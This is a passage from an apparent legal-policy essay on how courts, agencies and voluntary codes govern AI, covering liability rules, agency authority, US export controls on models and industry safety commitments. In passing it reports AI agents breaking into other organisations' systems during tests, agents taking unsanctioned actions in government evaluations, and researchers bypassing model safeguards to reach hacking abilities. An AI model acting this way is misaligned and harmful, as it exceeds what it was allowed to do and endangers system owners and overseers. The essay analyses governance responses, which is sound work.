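Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislatures usually make these problems worse. He sees the law as a bigger threat to the future than the reverse. Contract, property, fraud and the law of accidents already cover most of what people do with new machines, and he would let courts work out the details case by case.

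Dickinson argues that general rules last because they concern relationships between people, whatever devices those people use. Robbery is the same wrong whether the robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. A broad standard such as "reasonable care" also lets a later court fill in the details once it knows the facts, whereas a specific rule fixes them in advance. Dickinson accepts that specific rules give people more certainty. Most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit than a ban on unreasonable speed. But when a technology changes fast, a specific rule that is slow to amend will soon fit it badly.

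His cautionary example is the federal hacking statute. Congress passed it in 1986 to target sophisticated intruders and in 1996 extended it to nearly every computer connected to the internet. Once most people used a computer at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren*.

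Dickinson also doubts that lawmakers can know enough to write good rules for a new technology. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that no central authority can collect it. Some of it does not exist until people have to make a choice. Dickinson says he did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. Scientists have studied alcohol for generations and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. He therefore sees little hope that legislators can judge whether a law on deepfakes will do more to prevent deception than to suppress satire.

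Dickinson also objects to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. A large technology company has far more to gain or lose from a technology law than any one voter, and it has the experts whose advice legislators need. California passed its 2018 privacy law in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on language from industry lobbyists. Large companies could also bear the law's costs more easily than small ones could. The small social network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi when a state law required it to check users' ages. He acknowledges, however, that the California law gave people new rights.

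He supports this with a history of panics. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art". After Protestants used it to spread their ideas, the Church required approval for new books and drew up a list of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and punished unapproved works. In both cases, he writes, the authorities claimed to be protecting the public but were largely protecting themselves.

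People had good reason to fear early elevators, because ropes frayed and cars fell. Elisha Otis invented a brake that stopped the car if the rope broke, and in 1854 he demonstrated it by having an assistant cut the rope while he stood on the platform. Three years later a New York department store installed a passenger elevator, but removed it because customers would not get in. Courts applied the ordinary duty of care to elevator accidents, and legislatures added detailed statutes. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

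Dickinson concludes that new technology should be legal until it demonstrably causes harm, and that changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general". The ROSS appeal gives him some support, because the Third Circuit called it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

### How far his argument reaches

The history is the weakest part of the argument. Censors attacked printing because of the ideas it spread, which has little to do with whether a company should pay when its AI agent breaks into someone's computers. Some early elevator statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible, and elevators spread anyway. A list of needless panics also leaves out the cases where people worried too little, as they did about car emissions.

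The argument for general standards is much stronger, and they partly solve the problem of competing analogies. A court that asks whether a developer took reasonable care may not need to decide whether a chatbot is more like a book or a pharmacist. A general duty of care also applies from the day a product is released, so nobody has to wait six years to learn that carelessness is unlawful, though what counts as careless may stay unclear until courts have decided several cases. General standards help less in copyright, where "fair use" is already broad and judges still disagree about how it applies to AI training.

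Dickinson is right that a bad statute is hard to repeal, but a bad precedent can last just as long. The overbroad reading of the hacking statute remained possible for 25 years after the 1996 amendment, and the Supreme Court took 39 years to abandon its mistake in *Olmstead*.

His argument is weakest for harms that a court cannot remedy afterwards. He wants the law to respond after harm occurs, and he recommends private insurance for people injured when no one can be proved at fault. Insurance works well for car crashes, which are common enough for insurers to price. Private insurance compensates victims but gives the developer no reason to be careful, and a $1 trillion loss could also exceed what the victims' insurers can pay.

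Kolt also starts from the limits of foresight but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He focuses on "algorithmic black swans", rare and very damaging events that are hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight. AI is prone to surprises because new abilities can appear suddenly. One model failed at logic and mathematics questions until its developers simply trained it for longer, and then answered almost all of them correctly. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to produce English text, also learned to write computer code. A defect in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it, and competition rewards developers for releasing first.

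Kolt sees ignorance as a reason to prepare, as governments do for epidemics and financial crises. He wants regulators to try to anticipate large-scale harm and to use several different methods, so that one failure does not make them all fail. Those methods should be able to grow with the technology, and regulators should keep testing new ones. He would also give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing the costs and benefits of a rule. He wrote before the EU AI Act became law, so some gaps he found in the draft may no longer exist.

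This last proposal is open to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Dickinson gives the example of the US drug regulator, whose staff take the blame if they approve a dangerous drug, while hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. His approach is still better for libel, ordinary fraud and most accidents, where the damage is limited and courts learn from each case. Kolt has the better argument for events that could bankrupt the developer many times over, because there may be no useful second case.

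### Negligence or strict liability for AI agents

Anyone who leaves AI to the courts must still decide whether judges should apply negligence or strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes no matter how careful it was. This debate began largely with self-driving cars, and lawmakers are now having it about AI agents.

The main objection to negligence is that it is hard to prove. A person injured by an AI system may have to show that the company could have used a safer design, which is difficult when nobody can explain what the system did. According to Dickinson, several scholars therefore favour strict liability in some form. David Vladeck proposes it for fully autonomous machines when nobody can say who was at fault. Matthew Wansley would apply it to every crash involving an automated vehicle, even if someone else made a mistake. Andrew Selbst would not require injured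 people to prove that a safer design existed.

Courts can also ease the burden of proof without abandoning negligence. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a passer-by. The court presumed that the dealer had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall from windows unless someone has been careless. An American judge took a similar approach to Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. He let the claims proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software fault with certainty. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on knowing what ordinarily causes such an accident, and break-ins by agents are too recent for anyone to know what usually causes them.

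Mihailis Diamantis, who sees limits to strict liability, proposes a compromise in which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who does that task, human or machine. Suppose human drivers cause ten injuries per million miles, existing AI drivers cause two, and humans do 90% of the driving. The average is 9.2, so a new system that causes five injuries per million miles would pass. Once AI does 90% of the driving, the average falls to 2.8 and the same system would fail. The standard tightens automatically as machines improve, and courts don't have to examine a neural network. But the standard needs a well-defined task and plenty of accidents to count, and a general-purpose agent may provide neither.

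Strict liability seems the better rule for most harm that agents do to outsiders. The company that runs the agent chooses its permissions and keeps the records, while the victim has no part in the arrangement. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, because it pays even for accidents that care would not have prevented. The argument for holding a developer strictly liable is weaker when a customer deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime.

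But courts may not keep the rule strict. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, partly because negligence was so hard to prove. Dickinson notes that courts have since moved back towards asking whether the maker acted reasonably in cases about faulty designs and inadequate warnings.

Neither strict liability nor negligence solves the problem of a harm that exceeds what the company responsible can pay. The earlier calculation assumes strict liability, so the developer pays whether or not it was careful, yet its expected liability is only 5% of the expected harm. Under negligence the figure could be lower, because the developer would pay nothing if the victims could not prove carelessness. A rule requiring developers to take precautions before releasing a system would not depend on what they could pay afterwards.

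## How agencies stretch old powers or write new rules

An agency can require precautions before a product is released, but many of the statutes that give American agencies their powers are much older than the technology those agencies now face. Agencies therefore begin much as judges do, by asking how broadly they can interpret the old wording.

### From an old statute to a new rule

Congress often defines an agency's authority broadly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, may act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An agency with such authority can apply it case by case or write a general rule, and since 1947 the Supreme Court has left that choice largely to the agencies.

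The FTC chose to regulate data security through enforcement. It brought complaints against companies that had let hackers take customers' records, and settled nearly all of them. This let the FTC start at once and learn from each case, but other companies had to guess from the settlements what it expected. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the FTC had demanded reasonable security without telling the company what to do.

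A general rule gives everyone advance notice, but it takes more work. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal and explains its legal basis. Anyone may comment, usually within 30 to 60 days. The agency must answer the important comments when it publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. For the most significant rules, the agency must also estimate costs and benefits, and a White House office reviews both the proposal and the final version before publication.

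Opponents can then sue. The agency must show that the statute authorised the rule, that it followed the procedure and that it had good reasons. Courts can be strict about the reasons. By 1983 the road safety regulator had issued about sixty rulemaking notices on airbags and automatic seat belts. That year the Supreme Court rejected the regulator's repeal of a requirement for one or the other, because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone.

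### How long rules take

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. The slowest had taken nearly fourteen. In 2012 it examined 58 workplace safety and health standards and found an average of more than seven years.

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, blamed the buildup of procedure in a 1992 article that Dickinson draws on. He described rulemaking as "heavily laden with additional procedures, analytical requirements, and external review mechanisms". Critics call the result ossification. Each new requirement may be sensible, but together they make a rule so expensive to write and so easy to attack in court that agencies stop writing or updating rules. They turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but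 give the public less say. McGarity warned that this could make agencies less accountable and their decisions arbitrary.

The evidence for ossification is mixed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory in 2012 on four decades of rules from the US Interior Department. They found that the department had kept issuing many rules, mostly quite quickly, and that added procedure had a modest effect overall. But most federal rules are routine. McGarity's account fits costly rules that a wealthy industry opposes, and a binding rule on frontier AI would probably be one.

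The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets agencies skip advance notice of a rule for good cause, such as an emergency, and exempts military and foreign affairs functions. These exceptions matter because much of the federal government's recent activity on AI has relied on national security powers.

### Cable television

Early cable systems picked up television broadcasts with a tall antenna and sent them to homes by wire. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) detailed powers over broadcasters and telephone companies, but cable operators were neither. In 1959 the FCC decided that it had no general authority over cable and asked Congress for limited new powers, which Congress did not grant.

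The FCC then changed its mind, and by 1966 it had adopted rules for all cable systems because it feared that distant channels would draw viewers away from local stations. When a San Diego broadcaster complained that Southwestern Cable was bringing in stations from Los Angeles, the FCC restricted the company's expansion while it considered the complaint.

In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to regulate cable television. The 1934 Act applied to all interstate communication "by wire or radio", which was broad enough to cover cable. The FCC also had a duty to maintain local broadcasting and could not do so if it had to ignore cable. The Court therefore allowed regulation that was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibilities for television. It gave almost no weight to the failed request for legislation, because a later Congress's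 inaction is weak evidence of what the Congress of 1934 meant.

The ruling filled the gap sixteen years before Congress passed a cable statute in 1984, but it had two weaknesses. Because the FCC's power over cable came from its duty to broadcasters, the agency treated cable largely as a threat to broadcasting, and its rules held cable back in big cities for years. The limits of this ancillary power were also unclear. In 1972 the Court narrowly upheld a rule requiring larger cable systems to produce programmes, but in 1979 it struck down a rule requiring them to give channels to the public.

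### Tobacco

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an even better text, a statute that defined a drug to include an article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the FDA had said that this did not cover cigarettes sold without health claims. In the 1990s it obtained evidence that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and designed cigarettes to deliver it.

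In 1995 the FDA proposed to treat nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. It received more than 700,000 comments on the proposal. The final rule of 1996 restricted advertising and banned sales to anyone under 18, but did not ban cigarettes for adults.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the statute required drugs and devices to be safe for their intended use. The FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, so on its own reading it would have had to ban them. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965, all on the assumption that sales would continue. She also doubted that Congress would hand over a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the statute's words covered nicotine and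 that its purpose was to protect health.

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco nine years later. The 2009 Act barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright, which resolved O'Connor's objection, and ordered it to reissue most of the 1996 rule. The reissued rule took effect in 2010. The delay mattered because smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year when the Court ruled.

The Act also gave the FDA clear power to extend its tobacco controls to other products by rulemaking, so Congress did not need to pass another statute to cover e-cigarettes. They were already on sale when the Act passed, but the FDA did not finish the rule that covered them until 2016, seven years later.

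### Biotechnology

Biotechnology was different because several agencies already had relevant powers. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for laboratory work on recombinant DNA, but by the 1980s companies wanted to sell engineered products. The Reagan administration's 1986 Coordinated Framework divided these products among agencies under existing statutes. The FDA took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture took plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and certain microorganisms.

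The framework rested on the principle that regulators should look at what a product is and does, regardless of how it was made. Wang and colleagues give similar advice about AI. The principle worked well for medicines. When an engineered bacterium makes human insulin, the insulin needs a safety check, and the FDA had been checking drugs for decades.

Stretching an old statute worked less well when the statute had a different purpose. The Department of Agriculture relied on its power over plant pests, so it asked whether a developer had used genetic material from a pest. Many had, because a common method of inserting genes into plants uses a soil bacterium that causes plant disease. In 2011 the department decided that a herbicide-resistant lawn grass fell outside its rules, since its developer had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no pest DNA. The same grass made with the bacterium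 would have needed the department's approval. Regulation therefore depended on how the plant was made, which the framework was meant to avoid.

The department proposed new rules in 2008, withdrew them, and tried again several times. It issued final rules in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024. Dividing a technology among old statutes is quick and uses expertise the government already has, but it makes each agency's coverage depend on whatever concerned Congress when it wrote that agency's statute.

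### How the Supreme Court narrowed the route

*Brown & Williamson* became a foundation of the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The EPA had read its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as allowing it to require a shift from coal to gas and renewables. The phrase could mean that, but the Court held that a plausible reading was not enough.

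Supporters of the major questions doctrine think it keeps large policy choices with elected legislators. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress uses broad words deliberately, because it knows it cannot foresee new problems. Her objection is particularly strong for technology, since Congress could not have mentioned cable television by name in 1934.

Two years later, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* changed how courts treat ordinary ambiguity. Since *Chevron* (1984), judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they preferred another. Judges must now decide the best reading themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently. Congress can also delegate discretion openly, for example by telling an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

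The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, shows the effect. The FCC's power to impose it depends on whether broadband is an "information service" or a "telecommunications service" under a statute that predates most broadband. The FCC called it an information service in 2002, switched in 2015, switched back in 2017 and switched again in 2024. Deferring to the agency under *Chevron*, courts largely upheld the first three decisions, although they could not all have been the best reading of the statute. In January 2025 an appeals court decided that broadband is an information service and struck down the 2024 rules. The ruling gave companies stability, but the FCC can no longer change the classification as the technology or the evidence changes.

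An agency that wants to extend an old statute to AI therefore faces a harder test than the FCC did in 1968. A modest rule under a clear grant of power should survive a court challenge, but a licensing system for frontier models based on a general phrase in an old statute probably would not.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI avoided some of this difficulty by requiring only information. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industrial production for national defence and collect the information it needs to do so. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

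According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, developers had to notify the government before training and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that these disclosures were about to begin. The Commerce Department could start by surveying individual companies, but it needed a rule to require regular reporting. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, with a 30-day comment period, and expected it to apply to no more than fifteen companies.

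Critics said that a law about defence production had little to do with chatbots. The government could reasonably reply that the Act lets the president collect information "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, and that officials would struggle to plan for military uses of AI without knowing what companies are building. No court decided the question. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule.

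The effort had lasted less than fifteen months. A final rule could also have been repealed, but that would normally have required either another round of notice and comment, possibly followed by litigation, or an act of Congress. If a contested rule takes about four years, a president who wants one in force before the next election has to start almost immediately.

### What US agencies can require of frontier developers

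As of December 2026, no federal statute clearly lets an agency require safety tests before a frontier model's release. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Trahan's broader claim that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong." Agencies do have considerable powers over particular uses, customers and exports.

The FDA can review AI in a medical device, and the road safety regulator can order a recall of a defective self-driving car. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It can also compel them to answer questions, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer chatbot companions. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence unless the conduct breaks a specific rule or an earlier order.

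Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds no new duty for developers. It sets up a voluntary process in which the government may examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Officials define which models the order covers, using a classified test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, sets no penalty for refusing to take part, and gives the government no power to delay a release.

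Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair if companies expect retaliation for declining, and they have some reason to expect it. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One federal judge found this an unconstitutional abuse of power. A divided appeals panel later sided with the Pentagon on excluding the models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

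Export control is the strongest power an agency has used against a frontier developer so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

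The letter had the effect of a product recall, although Commerce has no power to recall a model. A company that could reliably identify foreign users, including its own foreign employees, would have been free to keep serving Americans.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce had never before treated a model itself, or access to one, as something it could control in this way. One of the two provisions the letter cites concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The other authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which are identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. The head of Commerce's export bureau told Congress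 that the letter had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under Commerce's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the reply never receives the technology, meaning the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's best counterargument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious. Commerce does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export.

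Commerce's past advice also weakens its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that remote use of software was not an export, and under *Loper Bright* a sudden reversal of a long-held view deserves little weight. A bill pending in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access is further evidence against it, though weaker than the six tobacco statutes because Congress has not passed it. In its defense, Commerce could cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who observed in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

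The courts may not settle the matter soon. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so there may be little left to decide. Congress also exempted export controls from the notice-and-comment procedure and from ordinary review under the 1946 Act, so a challenger must show that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. The administration plans to keep export controls as an option. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in October that they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

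The same exemption allows very fast rulemaking. Commerce filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because it regulates the use of physical chips that Commerce already controls. But it does not govern how developers train or test models.

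Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Crootof and Ard would call this institutional uncertainty, because Commerce has the legal power while other offices make the decision. The June order likewise gives Treasury a leading role in AI security, though the Brennan Center doubts that Treasury has the expertise. The government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, meanwhile, has lost a third of its staff. Only Congress can create and fund an independent regulator for frontier AI.

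### China's internet regulator

The EU's AI Office draws its powers from a statute written for AI, but the Cyberspace Administration of China used broader laws on cybersecurity and data to regulate generative AI. It published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and issued the final version with six other agencies in July, effective 15 August. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, which in practice means getting official approval before launch.

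Public comments changed the rules. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. But the regulator also uses the rules for censorship, since they require content to reflect "core socialist values", and a developer has little chance of beating the regulator in court. The final version exempts systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese company testing agents internally, as OpenAI was when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, would not need approval under these rules.

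## Soft law: codes, standards and voluntary commitments

In the United States, the limits on a developer's internal tests are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, six companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing among other things to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Congress had several AI bills before it but had passed none.

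### Why soft law usually comes first

Soft law usually comes first because no legislature has to pass it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, as BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* recounts. The EU's AI Act did not become law until 2024, by which time the OECD was already updating its principles.

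Soft law also crosses borders easily. Companies in Seoul and San Francisco can sign the same pledge, whereas a statute binds only the people its legislature can reach. Gutierrez (2021), in *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, lists these advantages along with room to experiment, and notes that critics most often complain of soft law's reliance on aligned incentives. A company has much less reason to follow a code that delays a profitable release than one that helps it win customers.

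*How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Gutierrez and Marchant, draws on a database built by their team at Arizona State University. It contains 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period, according to Tech Monitor. Only about three in ten mentioned an enforcement mechanism. That figure is a rough guide to whether programmes work, since some can work without a formal mechanism and a mechanism on paper may never be used. The survey ends three years before ChatGPT, so it covers general principles far more than rules for frontier models.

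### Standards and company frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes standards but does not regulate, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and manage those risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI describes twelve kinds of risk, from help with weapons to invented facts, and suggests actions for each. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can both follow it and accept very different levels of it.

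Leading developers have written more specific frameworks for their own models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The company generally sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework requires certain safeguards before the company develops or deploys the model further.

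At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

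The companies can also rewrite the frameworks. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model unless adequate safeguards were already in place. There is a case for both changes, because a cautious company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the Seoul promise was valuable mainly because companies were supposed to keep it even when doing so put them at a competitive disadvantage.

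### Government testing and the White House accord

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a similar voluntary basis and has no power to stop a release. These arrangements can give outsiders information they would not otherwise get. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten test runs.

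The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is less open. Officials kept the framework unpublished and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Developers who take part also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

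Officials discussed the details with more than a dozen companies on 4 August, according to the Chinese-language news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The review applies only to closed models, which users reach through the developer's servers, and not to open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is an odd choice from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June.

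OpenAI's experience adds to doubts about how voluntary the arrangement is. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, and officials approved some users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk, and called the result a "soft compliance system". Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria. While these are unpublished, companies cannot easily show that they meet them, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

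Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord, which is public and only two pages long. Its title refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

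Banks use a similar structure, which is sensible if the auditors are competent and free to criticise. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

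### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework, assess each model before release and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

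OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still meet the Act's binding duties, because the Code only explains how to meet them. A company that leaves the Code has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. The White House accord places no obligations on a company that leaves it.

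Researchers disagree about whether the Code will influence what companies do outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that it will not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only to European customers. The opposing argument is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for safeguards that developers build in during training than for incident reports, which a company can easily send to one regulator and not another.

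### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings, and to share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which would cover tests like the ones that went wrong in July. Governments commit to giving whistleblowers a confidential channel.

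The Paris declaration's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

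The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. These absences matter more than the signatures, because nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues put both developers below the frontier.

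The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the agreement lacks teeth. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories merely "recognize the value" of strengthening existing incident reporting. Their firmest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Its effect depends on those standards, and many countries have not yet written any for frontier models.

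### How well companies keep their promises

Two studies have scored companies in detail. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight promises companies made to the Biden administration, covering areas such as testing, security and research. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following summer. The researchers turned the promises into a rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

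OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was slightly over 50%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study attributes much of this to the design of the commitments. Their wording was often vague, and the White House created no way to monitor them or to tell the public what companies had done. It finds that a later set of White House commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, avoided some of these mistakes.

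A low score in this study does not prove that a company broke its promises, because even a careful company may prefer not to describe some of its practices, particularly on security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) interprets the result as showing that companies followed only half of their promises, which goes further than the evidence. The study does establish that two years later outsiders still could not tell whether companies had kept their promises.

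The other study concerns the Seoul commitments. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, when researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated as a number how much risk the company would accept, or said at what point it would stop developing a model.

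SaferAI graded the quality of the documents, so its percentages are not comparable with those of the White House study. Its standard was also demanding, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from about what a good safety plan contains. Still, companies were vaguest about setting thresholds and stopping when risks exceed them, which is specifically what the Seoul commitments were about.

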